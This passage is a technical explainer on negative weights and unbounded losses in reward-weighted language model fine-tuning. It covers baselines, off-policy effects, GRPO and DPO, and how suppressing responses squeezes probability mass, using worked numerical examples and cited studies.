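# Negative weights and unbounded losses in reward-weighted language model training

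## Weighted likelihood training and where negative weights come from

Reward-weighted training adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. A grader, which may be a person, a program or a second model, scores a set of responses to a prompt, usually sampled from the model being trained. The training method converts each score into a weight, which determines how it changes the model's probability of that response. Responses with positive weights become more probable, and those with negative weights become less probable. Methods differ mainly in how they convert scores into weights. Whether they allow negative weights matters because a loss that contains them can be unbounded, meaning that training can push it below any given number and no model minimises it.

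### Response probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes one number, the logit z_v, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The token probabilities are all above zero and sum to one, so one token can gain probability only if others lose some. The probability π(y) of a response y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Products over thousands of tokens become too small for a computer to represent, so software works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For the three-token response, log π(y) is about −1.02.

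Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses by minimising the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log π(y). As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is the same loss as in the initial training, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response counts. The loss cannot go below zero, because a probability is at most 1 and its logarithm is therefore at most 0. If the data contain several different responses to one prompt, the loss cannot reach zero either, because the probabilities of those responses sum to at most 1. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

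The weighted likelihood loss multiplies each response's term by a weight w(y). Write μ for the distribution the data came from, so that μ(y) is the frequency of response y. The loss is then

L = −Σ c(y) log π(y), with c(y) = μ(y)w(y)

The net coefficient c(y) is the total weight on log π(y) after summing every term that contains it. The summing matters when the same response is sampled more than once. Suppose one response appears five times in ten samples, and an unreliable grader marks it +1 twice and −1 three times. Its net coefficient is (2 − 3)/10 = −0.1, so training lowers its probability despite the two positive marks.

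Weighting changes little as long as no net coefficient is negative. The loss still has a lower bound, and the best model gives each response a probability proportional to c(y). Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that fine-tuning only on positively rewarded responses is ordinary likelihood training on a reweighted version of the data.

### Rewards, baselines and the source of the data

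The reward r(y) is the grader's score. Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the expected reward J = Σ π(y)r(y), the average score of the model's own responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. A program estimates it by sampling responses from the model and averaging r(y)∇log π(y). Taking a step with this estimate is equivalent to taking one step on a weighted likelihood loss with the reward as the weight. The expected reward and the weighted loss have the same gradient, up to sign, at the moment of sampling. However, the expected reward can never exceed the highest possible reward, while the weighted loss may be unbounded once some weights are negative.

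Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline b from the reward and use the advantage, A(y) = r(y) − b, as the weight. When the samples come from the current model, the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Its contribution is b times Σ π(y)∇log π(y), which is zero because it equals the gradient of Σ π(y), and that sum is always 1. In older reinforcement learning, "advantage" has a narrower meaning, the value of an action relative to the average action. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy weights" instead, because the formulas in current use rarely match that definition.

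The cancellation depends on where the data came from. Training is on-policy when the responses are fresh samples from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older model or another source. Off-policy, the loss with a baseline splits into two parts:

−Σ μ(y)r(y) log π(y) + b Σ μ(y) log π(y)

With b above zero, the second part lowers the probability of everything in the data, good and bad alike. Le Roux and colleagues express this through the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), a measure of how far distribution Q lies from P, which is zero only when they are equal. A positive baseline pushes the model away from μ in this sense, and a negative one pulls it closer. So a device that only reduces noise on-policy becomes part of the objective off-policy. (Developers also use the KL divergence as a penalty, to measure how far a model has drifted from a reference model,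 a frozen copy usually taken before training.)

Training data are normally off-policy, meaning that the model that generated the responses differs from the model being trained. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats this mismatch as inevitable in practical systems. Lambert gives two reasons for it. Developers take several gradient steps on each batch, so the model changes while the data stay the same, and the software that generates text often runs a slightly outdated version of the model.

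In principle, multiplying each weight by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y) corrects the weights, because the net coefficient becomes π(y)A(y), exactly as if the current model had produced the data. But the ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more probable under the current model than under the source, the ratio is about 21,000. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that the variance of such weights typically grows exponentially with length. They also prove that, without a KL term, an off-policy update of this type leaves the best possible model unchanged only if its weights are proportional to the full product. Practical methods therefore truncate the ratio or leave it out, and accept some error. Because the ratio is never negative, it can change the size of a negative weight but not its sign.

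### How weights turn negative

For example, a prompt asks for 12 × 15 with working, and a grader gives partial credit. The data contains four responses, each equally frequent.

| Response | Reward | Weight with baseline 0 | Weight with the mean (0.5) as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct working, answer 180 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| B: answer 180, no working | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C: sound method, slip at the end, answer 170 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
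| D: a wrong number, no working | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

With a baseline of zero, the model is trained to imitate every response. The weights sum to 2.0, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 50 percent, B 30 percent, C 15 percent and D 5 percent. Off-policy training to convergence on these four samples would produce a model that answers wrongly one time in five.

Subtracting the mean turns C and D into negative samples. Training lowers the probability of these responses because their weights are below zero. Subtracting the mean is the most common source of negative weights. Advantages measured from the mean sum to zero, so at least one is negative unless all the rewards are equal. Whether a response is a negative sample depends on the rewards of the responses it is compared with. If the other three responses each had a reward of 0.1, the mean would be 0.15 and C would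 get a weight of +0.15. These methods usually give one weight to the whole response, so when C's weight is negative, training lowers the probability of its sound method as well as its bad ending.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method of the Chinese company DeepSeek, also does this. It samples a group of responses per prompt and takes the baseline from the group's scores, which avoids training a second model to predict rewards. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this gives A a weight of +1.47 and D a weight of −1.18. The division magnifies small differences in nearly uniform groups. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the last response is only 0.075 below the mean, but its weight after the division is −1.73, which is more negative than D's weight for a plain wrong answer.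 Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts with little variation in their scores, and a variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each response with the mean of the others. For a group of four, this multiplies every advantage by 4/3 and changes no sign.

Decugis and colleagues show that with rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, if a share p of the responses is correct, each correct response gets the weight 1 − p and each wrong one gets −p. A single wrong response among four gets −0.75, while three wrong responses among four get −0.25 each. The upward and downward weights each total p(1 − p) times the number of responses in magnitude, which is largest when half the responses are correct.

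The baseline doesn't have to be the group mean. AsymRE, a method from Meta, deliberately sets it lower. With a baseline of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the weights in the example become +0.8, +0.4, +0.1 and −0.1, so C's weight is positive again. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) rewrites AsymRE's loss as the ordinary loss plus a term that imitates responses from an older version of the model, consistent with how the loss was split above.

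Negative weights can also come directly from the grader. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is right. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) score a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1. Used directly as weights, these scores raise the likelihood of right answers and lower that of wrong ones. Scoring +1 and −1 is equivalent to scoring 1 and 0, subtracting a baseline of ½, and doubling the result. If a method then subtracts the group mean, the two scoring schemes differ only by a factor of two. But when a method uses the raw score as the weight, training ignores a wrong answer scored 0 and makes one scored −1 less likely.

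The remaining route to negative weights needs no rewards. A developer lists responses the model should stop giving and adds a term that lowers their likelihood. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of this approach, intended to reduce repetition. When the model always chose the most probable next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5 percent in human text, so the paper penalised tokens that had already appeared. Its penalty, −log(1 − p) for a token of probability p, cannot go below zero. A simpler version puts a negative coefficient on log π(y). Developers use it in unlearning, which aims to remove private or harmful material from a model. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a repulsive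 term of this kind as an option in fine-tuning, applied to responses that a checker has marked as failures.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, is also a form of weighted likelihood training with negative weights, although its usual formula doesn't make this obvious. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the DPO gradient into a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response and a term that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. The two terms have weights of equal size, which shrink as the model learns to separate the pair.

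### Weights that stay positive, and the case for going below zero

Learning from scores does not require negative weights. Reward-weighted regression, an older method from robotics, uses the weight exp(r/β), which is never negative. The positive constant β sets how sharply the weights favour high rewards. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced the reward with the advantage in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* and tested the method on simulated characters. They start by asking how to improve as much as possible on μ, the source of the data, while staying within a fixed KL divergence of it. The solution is proportional to μ(y)exp(A(y)/β), and fitting a model to that distribution by maximum likelihood gives the weight exp(A/β).

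With β at 0.5, the weights for the four responses are 2.72, 1.22, 0.67 and 0.45. The model still learns to imitate D a little, and the best model would give it a probability of about 9 percent. Changing the baseline multiplies all four weights by the same positive factor, so they stay positive and the loss stays bounded below. A small β can still cause numerical problems by making some weights enormous (about 22,000 for A at β = 0.05), so Peng and colleagues cap them.

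Giving D a weight of zero would be enough to remove it in this example, because training would divide all the probability among A, B and C. The case for negative weights therefore has to rest on harder problems. If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from weights of zero, while weights of −1 at least make those answers less likely. (Subtracting the group mean also gives zero here, so the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO either.) Le Roux and colleagues argue that discarding failures wastes the computation spent generating them and keeps the model close to the source of its data.

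However, a negative weight lowers the probability of one response without specifying a better one, and the softmax shifts that probability to other responses that nobody has graded. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that in unlearning experiments with only a negative term, the model's usefulness soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Whether the information in a bad response is worth that risk depends on how far training can lower the response's probability before something stops it.

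## Why one negative weight can leave the loss without a minimum

Nothing in the weighted loss stops the probability of a negative sample from falling. If a response has a net coefficient of −0.1, halving its probability lowers the loss by 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The reduction is the same whether the probability drops from 20 percent to 10 percent or from one in a billion to one in two billion. Training can halve the probability any number of times, so the loss can decrease without limit.

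### The condition for a lower bound

Suppose a prompt has n possible responses, where n is finite and at least two, and a model can give them any probabilities that sum to one. The loss L = −Σ c(y) log π(y) has a lower bound if no net coefficient c(y) is negative, but a single negative coefficient makes it unbounded below.

Suppose first that no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive. Write S for their sum. Dividing each coefficient by S gives a distribution t(y) = c(y)/S, and the loss becomes

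L = S · [H(t) + KL(t‖π)]

Here H(t) = −Σ t(y) log t(y) is the entropy of t, which doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero only when π = t, so the lowest possible loss is S · H(t), and the model that reaches it gives each response the probability c(y)/Σc. (If a coefficient is exactly zero, the best probability for that response is zero, which a softmax can approach but never reach. The loss still has a floor.)

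Suppose one response, y⁻, has a negative coefficient. If the model gives it probability ε and splits the remaining 1 − ε evenly among the other n − 1 responses, the term for y⁻ is |c(y⁻)| log ε, which goes to minus infinity as ε goes to zero. Every other term contains log((1 − ε)/(n − 1)), which approaches a finite number. The sum therefore falls below any bound.

Positive weights on the other responses don't stop the loss from falling without bound, even if a good response has a coefficient of 1,000 and the bad one −0.001. They also push the bad response's probability down, because the good responses can gain the probability it loses. In a language model, the loss can fall without bound through a single token, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and goes to zero if any one of them does.

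Researchers encountered this problem before reinforcement learning on language models was common. In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) generated half-sensible sentences from the statistics of three-word sequences. They wanted to train a model to fit real text while assigning these sentences low probability. Subtracting one likelihood from the other would have given a bounded objective, because likelihoods lie between 0 and 1. But the logarithm of a difference doesn't split into a sum over examples, so the model could not have learned from one example at a time. Subtracting log-likelihoods keeps the sum but gives a degenerate loss that no training procedure can optimise. The researchers instead used a bounded penalty of the same form as unlikelihood training.

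Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, combined a negative term with ordinary training, lowering the log-likelihood of unwanted tokens and raising that of all the others. The negative term has no lower bound, so it can outweigh the rest of the loss. Word repetitions in the output rose 17-fold on one dataset and 38-fold on the other. A bounded penalty also produced disfluencies in the same tests, so the lack of a lower bound can't be the only source of harm.

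### A loss that diverges while the model improves

Three responses are enough to show both the divergence and its limits. The baseline here is 0.3.

| Response | Frequency in the data | Reward | Advantage | Net coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.35 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.09 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.06 |

As the probability of the third response falls, the other two responses' part of the loss is smallest if they share the remaining probability in proportion to their coefficients, about 80 to 20.

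| Probability of the third response | Loss from the first two | Loss from the third | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10⁻² | 0.23 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 | −0.83 | −0.61 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.22 | −2.76 | −2.54 |

The loss drops by 1.9 between the last two rows, but the model hardly changes. A thousand samples from the model in either row would almost certainly not include the third response.

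Gradient descent behaves just as mildly if the model consists only of three free logits, one per response. Substituting the softmax into the loss shows that each step changes a logit in proportion to c(y) − Sπ(y), where S is again the sum of the coefficients, here 0.38. For the third response this is −0.06 − 0.38π(y), which is always negative, so its logit keeps falling. Once its probability is negligible, the other two logits change in proportion to 0.35 − 0.38π(y) and 0.09 − 0.38π(y). The gap between them stops changing when these two values are equal, at probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16. From then on both logits rise at a rate of 0.03 while the third falls at 0.06. The loss goes to minus infinity, and the probabilities settle at 0.84, 0.16 and 0.

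This outcome is good, with the average reward rising from 0.68 in the data to 0.94 under the trained model. Imitating only the first two responses would have given them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, for an average reward of 0.92. The extra shift towards the first response comes from the negative weight, which adds 0.06π(y) to the push on each of the other logits and so favours whichever response is already more likely. This effect continues even after the third response's probability is almost zero.

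The loss can therefore diverge without ruining the distribution, which is damaged only if responses share parameters. A language model computes the logits of every response with the same network, so endlessly pushing down the logits of one response also changes those of the others.

Whether a loss is bounded is also a poor predictor of how quickly problems appear. With a baseline of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the third coefficient would be −0.002 and the loss would still be unbounded. But if the other two outputs shared the remaining probability as before, the total loss would become negative only once the third probability fell below about 10⁻⁸⁴.

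### The loss as a sum of divergences

Le Roux and colleagues locate the missing floor in a different way. Their Proposition 3.1 rewrites the loss for a reward r and baseline b as

L = constant + R⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π) − b KL(μ‖π)

R⁺ is the total positive reward in the data, Σ μ(y)r(y) over the responses with positive rewards, and μ⁺ is the data distribution over those responses, reweighted by their rewards. R⁻ and μ⁻ are the same quantities for the responses with negative rewards, with |r(y)| in place of r(y). The proof splits the sum by the sign of the reward, then uses the identity −Σ P(y) log π(y) = KL(P‖π) + H(P), where H(P) is the entropy of P and does not depend on π.

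A KL divergence has no maximum, and it becomes infinite when π gives zero probability to an output that has positive probability under P. Adding the divergence to the loss pulls the model towards P, where the divergence reaches its minimum of zero. Subtracting it pushes the model away from P, and the loss can then decrease without limit.

In the three-response example no reward is negative, so the R⁻ term is absent and the loss is

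L = constant + 0.68 KL(μ⁺‖π) − 0.3 KL(μ‖π)

The distribution μ⁺ gives the third response no probability because its reward is zero. As the model's probability for that response approaches zero, the first divergence therefore stays finite, while the second grows without limit. This unbounded growth comes entirely from the baseline, even though the grader never gave a negative score.

A minus sign in this formula doesn't always make the loss unbounded, because the terms can cancel. If every response had a reward of 1, μ⁺ would equal μ, and a baseline of 0.3 would leave 0.7 KL(μ‖π), which has a minimum. The reliable test is the sign of each net coefficient. A negative baseline can restore the minimum by pulling π towards μ, but Le Roux and colleagues note that it generally has to be as low as the lowest reward to guarantee stability. At that point no weight is negative, and the information in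 the bad responses is lost.

### When positive weight outweighs negative weight

It seems natural to expect training to be stable as long as the good samples outweigh the bad ones. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, prove a theorem that appears to support this. Let P be the total positive weight in the data, N the total size of the negative weight, and ρ = N/P. Let t₊ be the point that training would reach on the positive samples alone, and t₋ the weighted average position of the negative samples. When ρ is below 1, the pushes balance at the signed target

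t* = t₊ + (ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (t₊ − t₋)

The signed target lies beyond t₊, on the side away from the negative samples. The paper's Theorem 4.3 distinguishes four cases for training on fixed data.

| Ratio ρ | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training settles at t₊, provided the model can reach it |
| Between 0 and 1 | Training settles at t* if the model can reach it, and otherwise no finite solution exists |
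| Exactly 1 | The model drifts at a constant rate forever, unless t₊ and t₋ coincide |
| Above 1 | No stable solution exists, and any point where the pushes balance repels the model |

The condition on what the model can reach reconciles the second row with the proof that one negative coefficient is enough to remove the minimum. The effect of this condition depends on the kind of model.

Suppose a controller chooses a steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width, and training moves only the centre. If the good samples average 10 degrees, the bad ones average 4 degrees and ρ is 0.5, the signed target is 10 + 1 × 6 = 16 degrees. With ρ at 0.9, it is 10 + 9 × 6 = 64 degrees. That may be a terrible angle, but the centre can move anywhere on the number line, so the loss has a minimum whenever ρ is below 1. The curve can lower the probability of an angle only by moving away from it, and it eventually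 loses more on the good samples than it gains on the bad ones.

A softmax can lower the probability of one response and leave the rest in proportion, but it cannot make a probability negative. For a finite set of responses, the signed target is c(y)/Σc, the same formula as the minimiser in the bounded case. If any net coefficient is negative while the sum is positive, the target contains a negative probability, so no softmax can match it. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.06/0.44, or about 0.14, and the target is (0.92, 0.24, −0.16). Gradient descent on free logits moves towards the valid distribution nearest to this target in Euclidean distance, which is (0.84, 0.16, 0).

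A stable solution with ρ between 0 and 1 therefore requires positive and negative weights to fall on the same responses, so that every net coefficient is positive. Suppose an inconsistent grader gives response X a total weight of +0.4 from some samples and −0.1 from others, and gives response Y +0.3 and −0.2. The net coefficients are 0.3 and 0.1. The positive samples alone would give X a probability of 57 percent, and the negative ones raise that to 75 percent, where training stops. But if Y had received +0.2 and −0.3 instead, its net coefficient would be −0.1, the target would be 150 percent for X and −50 percent for Y, and the loss would have no minimum. Long answers rarely repeat exactly, but right and wrong solutions often share their first few tokens, and the same cancellation applies there token by token.

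The sum of the net coefficients, P − N, equals the average reward in the data minus the baseline, so ρ is below 1 when the baseline is below the average reward and above 1 when the baseline is above it. Subtracting the mean, as GRPO does, makes ρ exactly 1. In the example, a baseline of 0.68 gives coefficients of 0.16, −0.024 and −0.136, and the logits change by these amounts at every step, whatever the current probabilities are. The first response ends up with all the probability, and the probabilities of the other two fall to zero, even though the second has a reward of 0.6.

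A GRPO run won't necessarily drift away, because Huo and colleagues assume frozen data, fixed advantages and unlimited reuse, while practical systems replace their data regularly. Their theorem also covers only stability, not whether the resulting model is useful. In their controlled experiments, moving moderately beyond t₊ could raise the reward on held-out data.

### A training loss below zero

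Wa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization*, recorded the divergence in practice. They trained three generators of drug-like molecules, using a program that scores how closely a molecule's three-dimensional shape matches that of a known compound. One version of their method weighted each molecule's loss by its advantage, so molecules that scored below average received negative weights. By their Proposition 1, the total loss has no lower bound whenever the ordinary loss on a negatively weighted molecule can grow without limit. The argument doesn't require an exact likelihood, so it also covers two of their generators, which were trained on a bound on the likelihood.

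The recorded training loss behaved as the proposition predicts. With signed weights it crossed zero and kept falling, while in every other version it stayed above a floor. The continued fall is the sign of a missing minimum, whereas crossing zero is expected. Because the advantages sum to zero, the signed loss is half the difference between the average loss on the better molecules and the average loss on the worse ones. It becomes negative as soon as the model assigns the worse molecules lower probability than the better ones, which is the purpose of the training.

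The quality of the molecules did not follow the loss curve closely. Wa and colleagues compared the average similarity score of the best 1,000 molecules with the result of each generator's usual optimiser. SAFE-GPT gained 0.088 with both signed and positive weights, and GenMol gained 0.012 with signed weights and 0.010 with positive ones. Only InVirtuoGen did worse with signed weights, gaining 0.003 against 0.049 with positive ones. A genetic search without training gained 0.032 on InVirtuoGen, so the signed updates were worse than not training it. These averages come from three runs per setting, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Each round of training also took only one small step with a capped gradient and mixed in new molecules, which limited how far any one molecule's probability could fall.

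### Why fresh samples avoid the problem

On-policy, REINFORCE maximises the expected advantage, Σ π(y)A(y), which multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, not the logarithm of that probability. The third response in the example contributes −0.3π(y) to this sum. This contribution reaches its maximum, zero, when the response's probability falls to zero. The sum always lies between the lowest advantage, −0.3, and the highest, 0.7.

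On-policy, the expected push on a response's logit is the response's probability, π(y), times the difference between its advantage and the model's average advantage, so the push shrinks toward zero as that probability does. Suppose the first two responses keep their ratio of 84 to 16. The push on the third response's logit is about −0.009 when its probability is 1 percent and about −0.0000009 when its probability is one in a million. With fixed off-policy data, the push is only slightly weaker at the lower probability, at −0.060 compared with −0.064.

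Sampling from the model produces this weakening automatically. As Le Roux and colleagues explain, a response that is unlikely under the model seldom appears in its samples. A response with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples. Its update is still as large as ever when it does appear, so the protection comes entirely from its rarity. In a fixed dataset, the third response makes up a fifth of the samples on every pass, however small its probability under the model becomes.

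A bounded objective can lead to a more extreme distribution than an unbounded one. Cao and colleagues point out that the expected reward is linear in the model's distribution, so without a KL penalty its maximum usually lies at the edge of the set of distributions. In the example, maximizing the expected reward gives the first response a probability of 1, while the unbounded off-policy loss, with its baseline of 0.3, leaves the second response with 16 percent.

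On-policy training is also safe only while the samples come from the current model. Even then, a batch contains negative weights, so the weighted loss on it has no lower bound. Its gradient matches that of the expected reward for the first step only. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a tutorial for newcomers to reinforcement learning, warns that continuing to minimise the loss on one batch can send it to minus infinity, and that the model's performance will usually collapse. It advises ignoring the loss and watching the average reward.

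Arnal's *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* similarly finds that on-policy updates can safely use both good and bad samples, while off-policy updates do better with more emphasis on the good ones. The analysis guarantees an improvement when the baseline is below the expected reward, the same threshold that separates ρ < 1 from ρ > 1.

Staying on the right side of that threshold is not enough for a real language model. Le Roux and colleagues used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to generate 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset. They then trained the model on these solutions in a single pass, weighting correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline or KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the version that had generated the data. By the end, most of its output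 lacked the phrase that introduces a final answer. Only about a third of the solutions were wrong, which puts ρ near 0.5 overall. With free logits, weights in that ratio would have removed the wrong solutions and left the right ones in place.

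## What repeated negative updates do to the model

The negative weight in the three-response example did no harm, but a language model's responses share parameters, so damage can build up. The amount depends first on how far a single update moves each logit.

### The push on each logit

For a response of a single token y, the log-probability is log π(y) = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u). The derivative of the first term is 1 for z_y and 0 for every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_v is exp(z_v)/Σ_u exp(z_u), which is π(v). Therefore

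∂ log π(y)/∂z_y = 1 − π(y)

∂ log π(y)/∂z_v = −π(v) for every other token v

A positive update moves the logits in this direction, and a negative update moves them in the opposite direction. Both change the token's own logit by an amount proportional to 1 − π(y), which is 0.5 when the token has a probability of 50 percent. Repeated positive updates shrink this factor to 0.01 by the time the probability reaches 99 percent, while repeated negative updates increase it to 0.99 by the time the probability falls to 1 percent.

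Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, argue that models trained on signed log-likelihoods collapse because positive updates shrink as training continues, while negative updates grow. However, the push against a token cannot exceed 1, so it grows a lot only for tokens the model was almost sure of. It can grow a hundredfold for a token that starts at 99 percent probability, but only from 0.9 to 1 for one that starts at 10 percent. For most unlikely tokens, the problem is that the push never fades.

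### Suppressing the same response again and again

Huo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call self-amplification. Suppose training applies the same negative advantage A to the same response at every step, with step size η. Let D be the response's surprisal, −log π(y), and let R be the squared length of the gradient of D with respect to the model's outputs. Then after each step t

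D_{t+1} ≥ D_t + η|A|R_t and R_{t+1} ≥ R_t

Each negative update makes the response less likely, and the next update is at least as strong. With a positive advantage and small enough steps, the surprisal falls and the gradient doesn't grow. The proof requires the surprisal to be convex in the model's outputs, so that increasing it by following its gradient, as a negative update does, never makes the gradient smaller.

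How steep the surprisal becomes under repeated negative updates depends on the kind of model. For a softmax with logits z, the surprisal of output y is log Σ_u exp(z_u) − z_y. Once z_y is very low, it hardly affects the sum, so each further unit it drops raises the surprisal by about one. The norm of the gradient with respect to the logits can't exceed √2.

A Gaussian policy chooses a number from a bell curve of fixed width σ. The surprisal of a penalised number a is a constant plus (a − m)²/2σ², where m is the centre of the curve. The slope of this parabola grows in proportion to the distance between a and m, without limit. For the steering controller, each repeated update against one bad angle multiplies the distance between that angle and the centre by 1 + η|A|/σ². If this factor is 1.1, a gap of 6 degrees grows to about 700 degrees in 50 updates.

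A bounded gradient still drives a token's probability towards zero quickly. Huo and colleagues show that if one token has a negative weight of size q and nothing counteracts it, its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), eventually fall at a rate between q and 2q, so its probability decays exponentially. The rate is close to q when many other tokens share the remaining probability evenly. It is close to 2q when one other token has almost all of it, because that token's logit rises as fast as the penalised token's logit falls.

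### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training repeatedly takes a step of size one against the third. The first step changes their logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99.

| Steps against the third token | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
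| 3 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0000006 |

The second token loses half its probability in the first step, although nothing penalised it. The first token gains 0.056 in that step, and about 85 percent of the gain comes from the second token, because the third started with a probability of only 0.01. After five steps the second token has lost 99 percent of its original probability.

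This happens because a negative update raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The second token's logit rose by 0.09 and the first token's by 0.90. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the second token became less likely relative to the first.

The same step against the first token changes the logits by −0.10, +0.09 and +0.01 and gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. Both other tokens gain probability, and the distribution becomes slightly less concentrated.

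For small steps, an exact rule separates winners from losers. When training penalises token y, another token v gains probability only if

π(v) > Σ_u π(u)² − π(y)

The sum is the chance that two independent samples from the model agree, so it is high when the model is confident. In the example it is about 0.82. When the penalty falls on the third token, the threshold is 0.81, and the second token's probability is far below it. When the penalty falls on the first token, the threshold is negative and every other token gains probability.

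Positive weights can stop this drift. The previous section's example also pushed probability towards the likelier response, but the second response kept 16 percent of the probability because its coefficient was positive. The tokens most at risk are therefore reasonable alternatives that appear in no good sample in the data.

### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier, they prove that a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised option and always raises that of the most likely other option. The remaining options can rise or fall, depending on the shape of the distribution.

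They demonstrated this with a small classifier with 50 options. When all the options were about equally likely, a negative update spread the removed probability evenly. In the second test, a handful of options were much likelier than the rest, and penalising the most likely one moved its probability to three others in that group, leaving the remaining options almost unchanged. The third test used the same model but penalised an option with a probability of about 0.00001. The top option rose sharply and all the others fell, including the three that had gained in the second test.

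The contrast bears directly on off-policy training, because responses from another source often contain tokens the model considers unlikely, and penalising those squeezes harder.

Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in DPO. They trained open models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the training data, such as paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses and unrelated sentences.

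As DPO continued, the likelihood of all these responses fell, including the preferred ones, which had risen at first. To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most probable next token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the preferred responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90. DPO had made the model much more certain of its first choices, whether or not they were good, which may explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases.

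If the squeezing happens because rejected responses are unlikely, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by first fine-tuning a 1.8-billion-parameter model on both the preferred and the rejected responses. During DPO, the other responses then lost likelihood more slowly and the top tokens gained less. Two AI judges compared this model with one that had been fine-tuned only on the preferred responses before DPO.

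| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Fine-tuning on rejected responses made the model slightly worse at first and better after DPO, as the squeezing account predicts. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree. Many of the rejected responses were reasonable, so some of the benefit may also come from the wider range of acceptable answers in the first stage.

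*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. Although DPO's weights shrink for these responses, the gradient is often still too large, even when the loss is small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

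The evidence that squeezing determines the outcome of a whole training run is weaker. The likelihood curves in Ren and Sutherland's experiments reflect the combined effect of the positive and negative parts of the loss. Wang and colleagues separated the two parts. They collected a fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts, then used earlier checkpoints to calculate whether the negative part alone would have moved the model towards those answers.

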